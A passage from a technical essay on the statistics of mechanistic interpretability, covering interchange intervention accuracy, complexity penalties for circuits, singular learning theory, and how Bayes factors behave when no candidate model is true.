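Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The candidate algorithm first computes $V=a+b$ and then adds $c$. The analyst claims that a particular group of units, $L$, holds $V$.

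1. Choose an original input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 7).
2. Run the algorithm on the source input. $V$ is 9.
3. Run the algorithm on the original input with $V$ fixed at 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12, which is the prediction.
4. Run the network on the source input and record the activations of $L$.
5. Run the network on the original input, but overwrite $L$ with the recorded activations and let the later layers work from them.
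6. Check whether the network's output is 12.

A match is informative because other hypotheses about $L$ predict other outputs. If $L$ held $b+c$, the network would output 1 + 12 = 13. If $L$ held the final total, the output would be 16, and if $L$ played no part in the sum, the output would stay at 6. The network's answers to ordinary sums can't distinguish these four hypotheses, because all four are compatible with a network that always adds correctly.

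The analyst repeats the test on a set $\mathcal P$ of input pairs, each with an original $o$ and a source $s$. As *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines it, IIA is the proportion of pairs on which the outputs match:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(o,s)\in\mathcal P}\mathbf 1\big[N_{L\leftarrow L(s)}(o)=A_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(o)\big],$$

where $N$ is the network, $A$ the algorithm, and the subscripts mark the swaps. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) points out that this overall figure hides where the failures fall. An IIA of 0.9 could come from failures scattered at random, or from complete failure on one kind of input, as with the two-word names in the ten-prompt example.

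IIA also depends on how much the swaps disturb the network. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer. When each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two agreed on 99% of trials. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to 69%.

Analysts seldom know $L$ in advance. A common method, distributed alignment search, learns $L$ by adjusting a set of directions in activation space until swaps along those directions reproduce the algorithm's outputs as often as possible. The variable's location is then a fitted parameter, like a connection strength in DCM.

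*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) considers four families of algorithms that the language model Qwen3-1.7B might use to predict sequences, and examines the model's activations with probes and IIA. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, warn that alignment between an algorithm and a network is necessary but not sufficient for the network to implement the algorithm.

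### What the scores leave out

Neither circuit error nor IIA involves a prior. An algorithm with an IIA of 0.97 therefore outranks one with 0.96, even if a network seemed far less likely to learn the first.

These scores also don't penalize complexity. Asiaee scored five circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 144 attention heads. Each score was the share of normal behaviour restored by copying the circuit's activations from a normal prompt into a run on a corrupted one. A circuit of three heads scored 0.964 and a circuit of thirteen scored 0.972, but the scores don't show whether the gain of 0.008 justifies ten more heads.

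A prior would determine how much better a larger circuit must explain the test results to be preferred over a smaller one. Suppose the analyst considers the two sizes equally probable, and all circuits of a given size equally probable. There are about 490,000 ways to choose three heads from 144, and about 10¹⁸ ways to choose thirteen. The log prior probability of any particular thirteen-head circuit is therefore about 28 nats lower than that of any particular three-head circuit. Whether the extra 0.008 makes up for this difference depends on how probable each circuit makes the test results, which neither hypothesis specifies.

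The same gap affects fitted locations. If an algorithm's variable could sit in any of the 144 heads, and only one head fits, averaging over the heads divides the evidence by about 144, which lowers the log evidence by 5 nats. IIA uses the best head with no penalty for the search. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) takes this to the extreme, proving that a flexible enough map can always align a network with an algorithm. Its experiments find such alignments even in networks that can't do the task.

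The scores do not measure how probable a candidate is relative to its rivals. Two incompatible candidates can both have an IIA of 1, and exhaustive searches of small networks find many such ties. Asiaee's method gives confidence intervals that stay valid when an analyst watches the results come in and stops early. For the GPT-2 circuits, the intervals extended about 0.005 either side of the score after 2,000 trials. Asiaee says this solves estimation but not identification, since a precise score can still belong to the wrong mechanism. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends resampling the data to see whether the same circuit comes back, which measures the stability of the search. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localized in it, and whether it contains anything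 superfluous. Such tests can reject a circuit, but they do not assign a probability to one that passes, and a rival may pass them too.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) treat complexity most explicitly, in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They split the quality of an explanation into faithfulness and complexity, drawing on the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation is the one that allows the shortest overall description. Description lengths correspond to negative log probabilities, so this approach is similar to Bayesian comparison. However, they aim to find concise explanations and do not assign probabilities to competing ones.

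### Queries, explanations and errors

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues propose a framework that could connect these scores to statistical inference. They define an interpretability task by three choices. The analyst chooses a distribution $\mu$ over causal queries, which are questions such as "what would the network output if this activation had that value?" The analyst also chooses a class $\mathcal E$ of admissible explanations, and a measure $D$ of the error in an explanation's answer. The best explanation $e$ is the one with the lowest expected error,

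$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb E_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathcal C),S_e(q)\big)\big],$$

where $q(\mathcal C)$ is the true answer to query $q$ for the network on the chosen inputs, and $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer.

In the three-number example, $\mathcal E$ contains the four hypotheses about $L$, each query swaps $L$ between a random pair of inputs, and $D$ is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. $L_\mu(e)$ is then one minus the IIA that unlimited testing would give. In circuit discovery, $\mathcal E$ contains subgraphs of the network, each query disables parts of the network, and $D$ is typically a KL divergence.

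They call a task identifiable if a single explanation has the lowest expected error, apart from differences the analyst has agreed to ignore. Identifiability depends on the queries as well as the network. If $\mu$ includes only ordinary sums, the four hypotheses tie at zero error, but including swaps breaks the tie. A larger class $\mathcal E$ can create new ties, because flexible explanations have more ways to give the same answers.

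For a Bayesian version, the analyst would put a prior $\pi(e)$ on the explanations and specify a likelihood for the computational traces $T_n$, the activations and outputs recorded while answering $n$ queries:

$$\pi(e\mid T_n)\propto P(T_n\mid e)\,\pi(e).$$

The prior could favour sparse or modular explanations, or draw on earlier studies. The analyst could also use the posterior to choose the next query expected to remove the most uncertainty. Méloux and colleagues present all this as future work and don't specify the likelihood. An average error of 0.04 is not a probability, so the error measure can't serve as the likelihood without a further assumption.

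Bayesian comparison of circuits remains a proposal. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have computed model evidence for candidate circuits in a neural network or applied DCM to a transformer.

### The nearest existing work

The closest study is *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which computes a posterior over sets of units in a small network that predicts the features of 350 animals. Twenty-four of the network's units represent the task, meaning which of 36 kinds of feature it should report. A mask sets some of these units to zero, so there are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible masks. Starting from a uniform prior, the study calculates how probable each mask is given that the network performs the task correctly. If the probable masks nearly always leave a unit unchanged, the network needs that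 unit for the task. Many strongly active units mattered little. The exact calculation for all 36 tasks took nearly 100 GPU-hours, and an approximation took about 1% of that.

The posterior depends heavily on the analyst's choice of likelihood, even when the network and the measured accuracies stay the same. With accuracy $p$ as the likelihood, their posterior was too flat to be useful, since a mask with 95% accuracy was only 1.9 times as probable as one with 50%. They replaced accuracy with the odds $p/(1-p)$, which raised the ratio to 19, and found that the results agreed better with other measures of the network. If they had instead treated each of the 350 animals as an independent test that the network had to pass, the ratio would have been $1.9^{350}$, a log ratio of about 225 nats.

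A posterior over masks identifies the units a network needs, but not the algorithm they carry out. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that when an intervention changes behaviour, it establishes a component's causal relevance, but the same effect can fit several accounts of its causal role, meaning the operation it performs. If an analyst disables $L$ in the adding network and the sums come out wrong, $L$ matters. But we would expect wrong sums whether $L$ holds $a+b$, $b+c$ or the total, so the Bayes factors among these three hypotheses stay close to 1 however many times the analyst repeats the test.

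The rest of the system can also respond to the intervention. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, while permanently destroying it causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits, so its effect overstates the region's contribution. In language models, the effect of disabling an attention head can instead understate the head's contribution, because later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. Hu and colleagues recommend first stating the proposed operation, then deriving which downstream quantities should change, when and by how much, and which should stay the same. In Bayesian terms, this means choosing queries whose predicted answers differ between the rival roles.

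Other researchers have compared models of language models using only behavioural data. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) fits models of human perception, including a term for response noise, to language models' estimates. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) uses the random-effects method from the DCM literature, including protected exceedance probabilities. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) compares decision models by BIC and finds that the same "other-regarding" model fits best for 68% of people and 53% of language-model agents. None of these comparisons uses activations, so finding that the same model fits both people and language models best is not evidence that they share an internal mechanism.

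Two studies borrow dynamical methods from neuroscience. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, treat the residual stream as a system that evolves from layer to layer and describe the paths it follows. *Causal Graph in Language Model Rediscovers Cortical Hierarchy in Human Narrative Processing* (2023) comes closer to effective connectivity. It estimates how strongly each dimension of layer 4 influences each dimension of layer 9 in a small language model, then keeps the links above a threshold. This produces one graph, whereas DCM would fit several graphs and compare their evidence.

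### A system with no noise

A DCM of a network would need no balloon model, because an analyst can record every activation directly. The analyst can also overwrite activations, rerun any input, and calculate from the weights how a small change in one unit affects another, which is the kind of quantity DCM has to estimate. The open question is whether a much simpler description captures what all those known connections do together.

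The brain is easier in one respect, however, because recordings differ when an experimenter repeats a stimulus, and their scatter gives some idea of how large the noise is. A network's forward pass (one run from input to output) is deterministic, so the same input with the same intervention always produces the same activations. As Asiaee notes, chance enters only through the choice of inputs and interventions.

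Because the network is deterministic, a candidate with no noise term would have zero likelihood after a single mismatch. Nearly every circuit hypothesis simplifies the network, so nearly every one would fail. To keep simplified candidates in the comparison, the analyst has to add a noise term that represents everything the candidate leaves out. The network contains no such noise, so the comparison is M-open from the start.

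*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) is about teaching language models to ask useful questions, but one of its tasks, identifying hidden logic circuits, provides a simple precedent. Each hypothesis predicts a definite answer to every question, and the likelihood assigns probability $1-\varepsilon$ to the predicted answer and $\varepsilon$ to the other, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Each additional mismatch therefore lowers a hypothesis's log-likelihood by $\ln 99$, or 4.6 nats. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the reduction would be 2.2 nats. Hypotheses with the same number of mismatches have equal likelihoods at either value.

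A language model's final output is a partial exception because it is already a probability for each possible next word. If a candidate also produces such probabilities, the analyst can sample words from the network and score the candidate on them without inventing any noise. The expected log Bayes factor between two candidates is the number of sampled words times the difference between their KL divergences from the network. This works only for the output, and the analyst still decides how many words to sample.

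### How the analyst's choices set the Bayes factor

For internal quantities, the obvious choice is Gaussian noise, as in DCM. Let $y_i$ be a quantity recorded on prompt $i$, and $f_k(x_i)$ the value that candidate $k$ predicts. If the noise has a fixed variance $\sigma^2$ and neither candidate has free parameters, the normalizing constants cancel and the log Bayes factor is

$$\ln\mathrm{BF}_{12}=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(y_i-f_2(x_i))^2-(y_i-f_1(x_i))^2\Big]=\frac{n\,(E_2-E_1)}{2\sigma^2},$$

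where $E_k$ is candidate $k$'s mean squared error. For a given difference in error, the log Bayes factor grows in proportion to the number of prompts and to one over the variance. The analyst chooses both.

Suppose the mean squared errors are 0.49 and 0.50. Both candidates are typically off by about 0.7, and they are almost equally bad. With equal priors, the comparison gives:

| Prompts | Assumed noise variance | Log Bayes factor (nats) | Posterior for candidate 1 |
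|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 50 | above 0.999999 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 50 | above 0.999999 |

An analyst can therefore go from near-indifference to near-certainty without improving either candidate. A variance of 0.01 is easy to criticize here, because it implies typical errors of 0.1 when the actual ones are seven times larger. A more careful analyst would estimate the variance separately for each candidate, which changes the log Bayes factor to roughly

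$$\frac n2\ln\frac{E_2}{E_1}.$$

This removes the freedom to choose $\sigma^2$, but the result still grows with $n$, from 1 nat for 100 prompts to 10 for 1,000 and 101 for 10,000. It would be about 404 nats for the 40,000 prompts that Mueller and colleagues generated for indirect object identification.

The formula also assumes that every prompt provides independent information. Repeating a trial in a brain experiment adds information because the noise is new, but rerunning a prompt through a network gives the same number every time. Entering a hundred reruns would still multiply the log Bayes factor by a hundred. Using 40,000 prompts that put different names into a few sentence templates causes nearly the same problem if a candidate errs in the same way on every sentence from a template. Counting each activation as a separate measurement has a similar effect. GPT-2 Small's residual stream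 has 768 numbers at each position, so 1,000 prompts would count as 768,000 observations from one position in one layer.

A complexity penalty provides little protection, because it typically grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations. At 40,000 prompts, the BIC penalty is 5.3 nats for each extra parameter. With a mean squared error of 0.49 against candidate 2's 0.50, candidate 1 could have seventy more parameters and still score about 33 nats higher.

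## What the mathematics guarantees, with and without the true model in the set

If one of the candidates is true, a Bayes factor that keeps growing with the number of observations leads to the right answer. Chib and Kuffner (2016) review the proofs in *Bayes Factor Consistency*. They call a Bayes factor consistent if, as the number of observations $n$ increases, $\ln\mathrm{BF}_{12}$ tends to infinity whenever candidate 1 contains the true distribution, and to minus infinity whenever candidate 2 does. For a fixed, finite candidate set, the posterior probability of the true candidate then tends to one, whatever the prior probabilities, as long as none is zero.

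### When one candidate is true

In the standard case, the guarantee assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, that each candidate has a fixed number of parameters and a prior that integrates to one, and that the candidates could be told apart with enough data.

The reasoning is simplest for candidates without free parameters. Each observation $y_i$ adds $\ln[p_1(y_i)/p_2(y_i)]$ to the log Bayes factor. If candidate 1 is true, the average contribution settles at a KL divergence:

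$$\frac1n\ln\mathrm{BF}_{12}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_1(y_i)}{p_2(y_i)}\;\longrightarrow\;\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2)>0 .$$

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and the candidate models give heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Each head adds $\ln1.5$, or 0.405 nats, to the true candidate's lead in log-likelihood, and each tail subtracts the same amount. The average gain is $(0.6-0.4)\times0.405=0.081$ nats per toss. After 100 tosses the lead averages 8.1 nats, with a standard deviation of 4.0. After 10,000 tosses it averages 811 nats, with a standard deviation of 40. The average lead grows in proportion to the number of tosses $n$, while the standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt n$, so the true candidate eventually wins in practically every data set.

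How long this takes depends on how close the rival is to the true candidate. The true candidate needs about 37 tosses to build an average lead of 3 nats over 0.4, and about 14,500 to build the same lead over 0.59. Chib and Kuffner stress that the convergence is pointwise, not uniform, so no single sample size is large enough for every possible truth.

The size of the candidate set matters even when the set contains the true model. Chib and Kuffner cite a 2012 result by Johnson and Rossell on selecting predictors for a regression. If the number of possible predictors grows about as fast as the square root of the sample size, then under commonly used priors the posterior probability of the true model tends to zero. The true model can still be favored over each alternative in a pairwise comparison, but there are so many alternatives that together they have nearly all the probability. Treating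 every subset of a transformer's attention heads as a candidate produces a set of this kind.

### How the penalty separates nested candidates

Two candidates are nested when one is a special case of the other. In the ten-prompt example, candidate A fixed a component's success rate at 0.9, and candidate B allowed any rate. If A is true, B also contains the truth, at a rate of 0.9, so both have zero KL divergence from the truth and only the complexity penalty can separate them.

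The penalty comes from the Occam factor, which shrinks as the data accumulate. After $n$ observations, the data narrow a parameter down to a range whose width is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so each extra parameter divides the evidence by a factor proportional to $\sqrt n$. With $k$ extra parameters, the log evidence falls by

$$\frac k2\ln n ,$$

plus an amount that stops growing. The larger candidate also fits some of the noise, but Chib and Kuffner note that this gain stays bounded. It averages $k/2$ nats. With one extra parameter and 1,000 observations, the penalty is 3.5 nats, and the larger candidate gains that much from noise in fewer than 1% of data sets.

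Evidence for a true, simpler candidate therefore builds up slowly. If A is true and the component succeeds on 90% of prompts, A leads B by 2.6 nats after 100 prompts, 4.9 after 10,000 and 7.2 after a million. If the true rate is 0.8, B leads A by 2.1 nats after 100 prompts and by about 439 after 10,000. Likewise, in circuits, data can quickly give overwhelming support to the claim that a connection exists, but support for its absence grows only with the logarithm of the sample size.

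### Candidates that more data cannot separate

The condition that enough data could tell the candidates apart fails when two wirings make the same predictions, as A and C did in the ten-prompt example. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) classifies what happens in this and related cases.

Two candidates can also contain the same true distribution but spread their priors differently. Yang and Zhu compare two candidates for a fair coin, one with a uniform prior on the probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and the other with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The prior density at the truth is 5 for the narrow candidate and 1 for the wide one, so the Bayes factor settles at 5 and the posterior probability of the narrow candidate at 5/6. In the same way, the posterior can keep favoring one of two wirings with identical predictions. This preference comes entirely from the priors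 on their parameters, but an analyst could mistake it for evidence about the wiring.

A less stable tie arises when the truth lies on the boundary between two candidates. Suppose the true strength of a connection is zero, and the analyst compares "the connection is excitatory" with "the connection is inhibitory". Yang and Zhu analyse an equivalent problem, in which a balance is fair but it reads too high under one candidate and too low under the other. However much data the analyst collects, the posterior probability varies from one data set to another as if drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, rather than settling at one half. In one data set in ten, one of the candidates therefore receives a posterior probability above 95%.

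How often this happens depends on the assumed noise variance. Yang and Zhu's formula implies that if the analyst assumes one-ninth of the true variance, about 58% of data sets give one candidate a posterior probability above 95%. If the assumed variance is nine times too large, almost none do. An attentive analyst can avoid being misled in this problem, because the estimated connection strength will be close to zero under either candidate.

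### Why the penalty is wrong for networks with redundant parameters

The $(k/2)\ln n$ penalty is derived on the assumption that the data narrow down every parameter. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) calls models that meet this condition regular. He calls a model singular if different parameter values can give the same predictions or if the data carry no information about some direction in parameter space. Watanabe lists artificial neural networks among singular models and argues that models built to extract hidden structure naturally become singular.

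Suppose a signal passes through two connections in series, with strengths $a$ and $b$, and only the product $ab$ affects the output. The settings (1, 0.5) and (2, 0.25) make the same predictions, as does every other pair on the curve $ab=0.5$. The model has two parameters, but the data determine only their product. Larger networks have many such redundancies. For example, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving the weights coming out leaves the output unchanged for common kinds of unit.

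For a model with $d$ parameters, Watanabe's theory replaces the penalty $(d/2)\ln n$ with

$$\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n .$$

The learning coefficient $\lambda$, also called the real log canonical threshold, measures how quickly the region of well-fitting parameters shrinks as the data accumulate. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number that determines a smaller correction. In a regular model, $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$, which gives the usual penalty. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that $\lambda$ is smaller than $d/2$ whenever the best-fitting parameters form a curve or surface instead of a single point.

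For the two connections in series, $\lambda$ is 1/2, whereas $d/2$ is 1. With 10,000 observations, the BIC penalty is 9.2 nats and the correct leading term is 4.6, so BIC understates the evidence by a factor of about 100. If the true product is zero, the best-fitting settings form the cross where $a=0$ or $b=0$, and $m$ is 2. The correct penalty then falls to about 2.4 nats, and BIC understates the evidence by a factor of about 900. Watanabe also works through a neural network with three parameters, for which $\lambda$ is 3/4 and $d/2$ is 3/2.

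The value of $\lambda$ depends on the unknown true distribution, but Watanabe's criterion, WBIC, can be computed without it. WBIC averages the negative log-likelihood over a flattened posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to the power $1/\ln n$. Watanabe proves that this average has the same leading terms as the negative log evidence.

Zhou, Ng and Zhang (2026), in *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding*, show how the wrong penalty can remove a true part of a mechanism. They simulate five variables joined by a chain of causal links, with hidden common causes acting on some pairs, and compare the true graph with one that omits the hidden cause shared by variables 1 and 5. With 1,000 samples and ordinary link strengths, the true graph has a clearly better BIC score, 16,224.5 against 16,558.0 (lower is better). Changing the sign of one link makes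 the model singular, and the two graphs can then produce the same distribution. The graph without the hidden cause now has the better BIC score, 16,023.6 against 16,029.3, while the two graphs' WBIC scores are within one point of each other.

Zhou and colleagues describe this as BIC failing to keep the true graph, but WBIC doesn't identify it either. At that setting, the observations contain no information about the piece missing from the smaller graph, so a tie is the right answer. An intervention could distinguish the two graphs. If an experimenter fixes variable 4, variables 1 and 5 should stay correlated under the true graph but not under the smaller one.

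Whether BIC's penalty counts as an error depends partly on the goal, because BIC can be a sound selection rule even where it approximates the log evidence poorly. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) studies factor analysis, which explains correlations through a few hidden variables and is also singular. It proves that, under explicit assumptions, BIC can still find the smallest of the models closest to the truth, even though that model need not have the highest evidence.

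Researchers also use the learning coefficient to study which algorithm a network learns. Here the data are training examples, and the posterior is over the network's own weights. *Patterning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as determining which algorithm this posterior favours among those with equal training loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the advantage as approximately $(\lambda_a-\lambda_b)\ln n$. After 10,000 examples, an algorithm with a coefficient of 40 leads one with a coefficient of 50 by about 92 nats. This preference could in principle supply the prior over mechanisms that circuit scores lack. But networks learn by gradient descent, not by sampling from a posterior, and *Math for AI safety* lists as an open question whether the theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent finds.

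Watanabe's theorem holds if the true distribution is in the model or if the model is regular around its best fit, but not in general if the model is both singular and misspecified. A simplified network proposed to explain a larger one is likely to be both, so the theorem may not apply to it.

### When no candidate is true

In an M-open setting, the posterior usually ends up on the candidate closest to the truth in KL divergence. Let $P_0$ be the true distribution and $D_k$ the smallest divergence that candidate $k$ can achieve at any parameter setting:

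$$D_k=\min_\theta\mathrm{KL}(P_0\,\|\,P_{\theta,k}),\qquad \frac1n\ln\mathrm{BF}_{12}\longrightarrow D_2-D_1 .$$

The parameter setting that achieves the minimum is called the pseudo-true parameter. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) gave the early general treatment, and *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters. Chib and Kuffner call the corresponding result for Bayes factors "pragmatic consistency".

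The limit depends only on the difference between the divergences. If $D_1=0$ and $D_2=0.01$, candidate 1 is true and leads by an average of 10 nats after 1,000 observations. If $D_1=3$ and $D_2=3.01$, both candidates are badly wrong, but the average lead is still 10 nats. An analyst can't tell these cases apart from the posterior probabilities alone.

Berk also found that when several parameter settings are tied for closest to the truth, more than one can remain in the limit, and the posterior need not converge at all.

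### Why the closest prediction can come from the wrong wiring

A candidate's operations affect the divergence $D_k$ only through its predictions on the inputs that the analyst tested. A candidate with a wrong operation that matches the true one on those inputs can therefore have a smaller divergence than a candidate whose wiring is nearly right.

Suppose a unit C adds two inputs and passes the sum through tanh, a function that levels off towards 1:

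$$C=\tanh(A+B).$$

An analyst who doesn't know this sets $A$ and $B$ to 0 or 1 and records C ten times at each of the four settings. Each recording has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The analyst has two candidates:

$$\text{additive: } C=aA+bB,\qquad \text{gating: } C=aA+bB+gAB .$$

In the gating candidate, B changes the strength of A's effect from $a$ to $a+gB$, just as an input can change the strength of a connection in DCM. In the true system, B only adds to the sum.

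The true values of C are 0 when both inputs are off, 0.762 when one is on, and 0.964 when both are on. The gating candidate fits all of these, with $a=b=0.762$ and

$$g=0.964-2\times0.762\approx-0.56 .$$

The additive candidate can't fit them all. Its best weights are $a=b=(0.762+0.964)/3=0.575$, which leaves an error of 0.186 at each of the three settings where an input is on. These settings account for 30 recordings, so the gating candidate's advantage in log-likelihood is

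$$\frac{30\times0.186^2}{2\times0.1^2}\approx52\text{ nats}.$$

The penalty for the extra parameter is $\tfrac12\ln40\approx1.8$ nats, so the comparison favors gating by about 50 nats. With equal priors, the posterior probability of gating is within $10^{-21}$ of 1.

The candidates can then predict C at settings that the analyst did not test:

| A | B | True value | Additive | Gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
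| 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.96 | −1.15 | −2.08 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.30 | 0.81 |

At $A=-1$, $B=1$, the gating candidate predicts $-0.762+0.762+0.56=0.56$. The true value is $\tanh(0)=0$, which the additive candidate predicts correctly. But the additive candidate fails badly when both inputs are 2, so it isn't better everywhere.

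The winning model describes something real, in that switching B on reduces the effect of A from 0.76 to 0.20 in the tested range. But it would be wrong to infer that B acts on A's connection, because no part of the system does the gating.

Collecting more recordings at the same four settings increases confidence in the wrong model. With 100 repeats of each, gating's lead rises to about 520 nats. Testing a new setting may not be enough to correct the mistake. If the analyst adds ten recordings at $A=-1$, $B=1$ and refits both candidates, gating still wins by about 24 nats, because it can adjust its weights to spread its error across the settings.

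The analyst needs both the true form, $C=\tanh(aA+bB)$, in the candidate set and an input on which it differs from its rivals. At the original four settings, the gating candidate can reproduce every prediction of the true one, so the true candidate leads by only one or two nats on average. With the ten extra recordings, it leads by more than 25 nats.

### Two equally wrong candidates

In the tanh example, nearly every repetition of the experiment would select the same wrong candidate. Misspecification can also make the winner depend on chance. Suppose a coin is fair, and the only candidates are a probability of heads of 0.4 and one of 0.6. The two are equally wrong, with a KL divergence of 0.020 nats per toss from the truth. With $x$ heads in $n$ tosses, the log Bayes factor for 0.6 over 0.4 is

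$$(2x-n)\ln1.5 .$$

The log Bayes factor averages zero. The excess of heads over tails, $2x-n$, has a standard deviation of $\sqrt n$, so after 10,000 tosses the log Bayes factor has a standard deviation of $100\times0.405$, or about 40 nats. A posterior probability above 0.95 for either model requires a lead of only $\ln19$, or 2.9 nats. This takes an excess of at least 8 in either direction, which occurs in about 94% of data sets.

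A fair coin can easily land heads 5,050 or 4,950 times in 10,000 tosses. The first result gives odds of about $4\times10^{17}$ to 1 in favour of 0.6 over 0.4, and the second gives equally large odds in favour of 0.4.

Yang and Zhu call this the fair-coin paradox. They calculate how often one candidate gets a posterior probability above 0.99:

| Tosses | Standard deviation of the log Bayes factor (nats) | Data sets with a candidate above 0.99 |
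|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 41 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 128 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 405 | 99% |

The log Bayes factor takes a random walk, moving up or down by 0.405 nats with each toss, and it spends less and less of its time near zero as the walk spreads out. The posterior probabilities therefore don't settle at one half each, even though the data contain no information favouring either candidate. A complexity penalty can't prevent this, since the two candidates have the same number of parameters. Even when the numbers differ, a penalty that grows as $\ln n$ is soon small compared with fluctuations that grow as $\sqrt n$.

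Free parameters don't remove the problem either. In another of Yang and Zhu's examples, both candidates estimate the mean of some measurements but assume the wrong variance, one too large and the other too small by an equivalent amount. In large data sets, almost all of the posterior probability again goes to one candidate, with each receiving it half of the time.

Whether this is a fault of Bayesian inference is debatable. Yang and Zhu argue that scientists' models are always simplifications and that such extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is undesirable. They are answering the view that the method is right and the user made a mistake by leaving out the true model. If the coin's probability of heads really had to be 0.4 or 0.6, 5,050 heads would be overwhelming evidence for 0.6, but the result would also be extremely unlikely, about 19 standard deviations below the 6,000 heads that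 0.6 predicts. Adding a fair coin to the set resolves the paradox, because the fair coin then leads 0.6 by about 184 nats.

### When one candidate is slightly less wrong

Exact ties are rare, but near-ties behave much like them for a long time. Yang and Zhu replace 0.4 with 0.42, which is closer to the truth and so must eventually win. After 1,000 tosses, its average log-likelihood lead over 0.6 is 7.4 nats, with a standard deviation of 11.5. In 14.8% of data sets, 0.6 still has a posterior probability above 0.99. This happens in more than 1% of data sets at every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

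Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, prove a general version. They let the average log Bayes factor and its standard deviation grow at the same rate, which keeps the comparison in this difficult range at every sample size. If the average is $\eta$ times the standard deviation, the posterior probability of the better candidate ends up near 1 with probability $\Phi(\eta)$ and near 0 otherwise, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $\eta=2$, the worse candidate receives nearly all the posterior probability in about one data set in fifty. As a remedy, they propose averaging the posterior over resampled data sets.

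Yang and Zhu's interest in the problem comes from evolutionary biology. Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees from DNA routinely get posterior probabilities close to 100%, sometimes for trees that contradict each other. A tree gives only the order in which species branched. To calculate the probability of the DNA sequences, biologists also need a model of how DNA changes along the branches, and that model is always simplified. Every candidate combines a tree with this simplified model, so every candidate is misspecified, even if one of them has the true tree. Similarly, a DCM can have the right connections and still be misspecified because its model of blood flow is wrong.

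In one simulation, Yang and Zhu generated DNA for four species, with different sites changing at different rates, and analysed it as though all sites changed at the same rate. The true tree had a very short internal branch, which made it hard to distinguish from the others. With 10,000 sites, the true tree's posterior probability was below 1% in 25.0% of data sets, and a wrong tree's was above 99% in 16.6%. With unlimited data, the true tree is selected here, because the model containing it is less wrong than its rivals. The tanh example shows that a true structure is not always selected, even with unlimited data. The additive candidate correctly leaves out any effect of B on A's connection, but it also leaves out the saturation, and its rival's lead grows with more data.

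### What makes the Bayes factor vary

In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) found this instability in published work on economics and in brain recordings, and looked for the features of a comparison that produce it. In one case, the developers of a well-known model of the US economy had compared it with eight restricted versions, and one version had a posterior probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 resamples of the data. In 35% of the resamples, one version had a posterior probability above 0.99, but which version it was varied among five.

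Their main theorem concerns linear regression. The true data $y$ are a vector of means $\mu_*$ plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_*^2$. Two candidates try to explain $y$ with different sets of predictors, and both assume a noise variance of $\sigma^2$. If the experiment could be repeated with fresh noise, the variance of the log Bayes factor would be

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ln\mathrm{BF}_{12})=\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\|\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2\|^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac12\Big(\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)^2\|H_1-H_2\|_F^2 .$$

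Here $\hat\mu_k$ is the list of predictions candidate $k$ would make if fitted to the noiseless means. The matrix $H_k$ turns the data into the candidate's fitted values, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

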